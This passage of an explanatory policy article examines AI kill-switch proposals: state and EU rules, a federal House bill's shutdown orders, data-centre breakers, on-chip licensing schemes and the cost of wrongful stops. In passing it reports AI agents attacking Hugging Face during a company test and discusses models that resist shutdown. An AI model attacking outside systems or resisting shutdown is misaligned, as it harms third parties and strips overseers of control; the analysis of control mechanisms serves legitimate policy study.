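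The most useful part of the California proposal is that an independent organisation would keep checking that the switch works. These checks would fill the gap in the House bill, provided they included a real shutdown and not just a document review. They could not begin immediately, because California created its framework for such organisations only in September 2026 and has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for joining it.

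California is also considering whether to make companies report more types of loss-of-control incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face attack. As introduced, the federal Frontier Act would bar states from imposing new third-party audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers, but one of its sponsors proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

Oregon Governor Tina Kotek ordered officials to develop safeguards for the AI that the state buys, and to consider requiring a kill-switch for certain systems. As a customer, the state can ask for this without a new law, but the condition would bind only companies that want to sell to it.

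The European rule is closer to requiring an emergency stop on a factory machine. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that the person overseeing them can halt them in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure. The law classes systems as high-risk by their use, for example in hiring or medicine, rather than by how much computing went into them, so it could apply to some of the medical software that Paul wanted to protect from such a requirement.

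A safe halt is sensible when an abrupt one might hurt a patient. But a button on a hospital's screen only stops that hospital from using the system. The model keeps running in a distant data centre, where it may be serving thousands of other customers.

### Stopping a model by closing access

A government can already get AI models suspended without a kill-switch law. In June 2026, an American export-control order led Anthropic to suspend its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic closed access to them without using a hardware switch.

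This is good evidence that legal authority and a cooperative company can be enough to take a model out of service, but weak evidence about an emergency in which the model resists. A company can close its customers' accounts while the model keeps running on the company's own servers. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from inside a company test, so closing customer accounts would not have stopped them.

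The method also fails if the company refuses. In that case, or if the developer's own commands had failed, officials would need the data centre to cut the power. But the House bill directs its emergency orders at the company that offers the AI system, which may rent its computers from another business. The bill might not cover the data centre's owner unless it also sold access to the model.

### Why operators and developers may hesitate

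The operator of a data centre is the natural choice to control a relay or breaker, since its staff know which cables feed which racks and can reach them quickly. NVIDIA's objection to switches in chips barely applies here. An outsider would have to enter the building to use a relay that has no network connection. A remotely controlled breaker creates some of the same risk, but for one site rather than every chip of a certain type.

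The more serious problem is that operators may not want to use the switch. Vermeer's warning about operators who face no liability for failing to act still applies if the law only requires them to have a switch. But an operator that stops a customer's model by mistake may immediately face a claim for damages. Legislators could reduce this imbalance by protecting operators who stop a system in good faith, while still holding them responsible for careless false alarms.

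A developer knows more about the model and can stop it at several data centres at once. It also has more reason to delay a shutdown, because the model is its main product and a competitor may be ready to take its customers. The developer's knowledge may also be incomplete, as it was when OpenAI's staff overlooked one version of the research model.

The main reason to give a switch to somebody outside the company is that an operator or developer that is breaking the rules can't be relied on to use it. A company that hides a training run from a regulator won't shut down its own hardware.

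### The argument over switches inside chips

A chipmaker could hold a switch that works wherever its chips are, even if they have been smuggled. NVIDIA argued in 2025 that such a switch would be a vulnerability others could exploit. A criminal who took control of it could demand a ransom from every owner of the chips, and a hostile government could shut down another country's data centres during a war.

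Advocates of on-chip switches propose three protections, all found in Petrie's designs: several parties must approve each licence, each batch of chips has its own key, and licences last long enough for owners to survive an interruption. Whether these are enough depends on who is trying to misuse the switch.

Separate batch keys protect well against a thief who obtains one key, since the other batches stay safe, but they do little against one who breaks into a vault containing all the keys. They offer no protection against the authoriser, which can refuse to issue licences for any batch.

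Requiring several parties to agree does limit the authoriser. If a licence needs signatures from k of n parties, the number that must refuse in order to stop the chips is

n − k + 1.

A foreign buyer might therefore want a licence to need two signatures out of five instead of three, so that four parties would have to refuse to block it, rather than three. But that would make theft easier. If each share has a 1 percent chance of being stolen, thieves would be about 100 times as likely to get enough shares to issue licences.

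The location of the parties matters as much as their number. If three of the five are American companies, a single American law could force all three to refuse, and the vote would not protect buyers abroad. A buyer would want no country to have authority over three of the five. That may be hard to arrange for chips designed by an American company, since the American government could make almost any arrangement a condition of export.

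Long licences give owners time to react. If each licence lasts 90 days and chips renew at different times, an owner who loses approval will have an average of 45 days left per chip. That is long enough to negotiate, go to court or move important services elsewhere. But a dangerous model could also keep running during that time.

On-chip licensing is therefore easier to defend as a way to enforce export rules or treaties than as an emergency stop. Foreigners also have much less to fear from a relay in the building than from on-chip licensing.

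Even a well-protected switch might put off buyers. A government that runs hospitals and tax offices on imported chips would give other countries power over those services, and Ansari expects many states to refuse. Some would buy from a supplier whose chips had no switch. If enough did, the switch would mainly control customers who were already willing to cooperate, and the chipmaker would lose sales for very little gain in safety.

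Foreign customers would not be independent even if the chips had no switch. Under the House bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order an American company to shut down a model that a hospital in Spain uses through its service, because the bill does not limit the shutdown to users in the United States. A country that wanted full control would need to run its own copy of a model on its own chips.

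### The cost of a wrongful stop

Operators may be reluctant to stop a model, but the worry with a government-held power is that officials will use it too readily. An official who fails to prevent a disaster may lose their job, while other people are harmed by an unnecessary stop. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the House bill raises concerns for businesses that depend on the models.

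Under that bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, and would have to obey it in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision.

Suppose a false alarm leads to an order against a model that earns $50 billion a year. If the company appeals at once and the Secretary takes the full five days, it will lose about $685 million in revenue. Its customers may lose more, and the bill offers no compensation to either.

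Switching to another provider would help a few customers but not all. If the stopped model handled 40 percent of the world's requests, moving them elsewhere would increase the load on the remaining models by two-thirds. Few providers keep enough idle accelerators to handle that increase. Moving users to an earlier version of the same model would avoid this problem, but it would only work if the earlier version didn't have the same fault.

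The department would have to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing its general rules. The bill doesn't apply that duty to individual emergency orders, which only have to be proportionate to the incident. It should, because a shutdown that is harmless at a software company might be dangerous at a hospital or power station. Such services also need a way to work without the model, since a fault or cyberattack could stop it without any order.

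The bill also has no rule for ending a stop. Orders don't expire, and the Secretary doesn't have to say what would make the model safe to restart. A stopped model, like a latched machine, needs someone responsible for the reset. Stopping and restarting should preferably be separate decisions. The operator, the developer and the government could each have the power to stop the model quickly, while a restart would require evidence that the problem was fixed.

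Wrongful stops would be more common if three parties could each act alone. If each had a 2 percent chance of ordering one in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 6 percent. That risk may be acceptable for a short network cut that any court or engineer can reverse the same day, but it would be much too high for a switch that burns out the chips.
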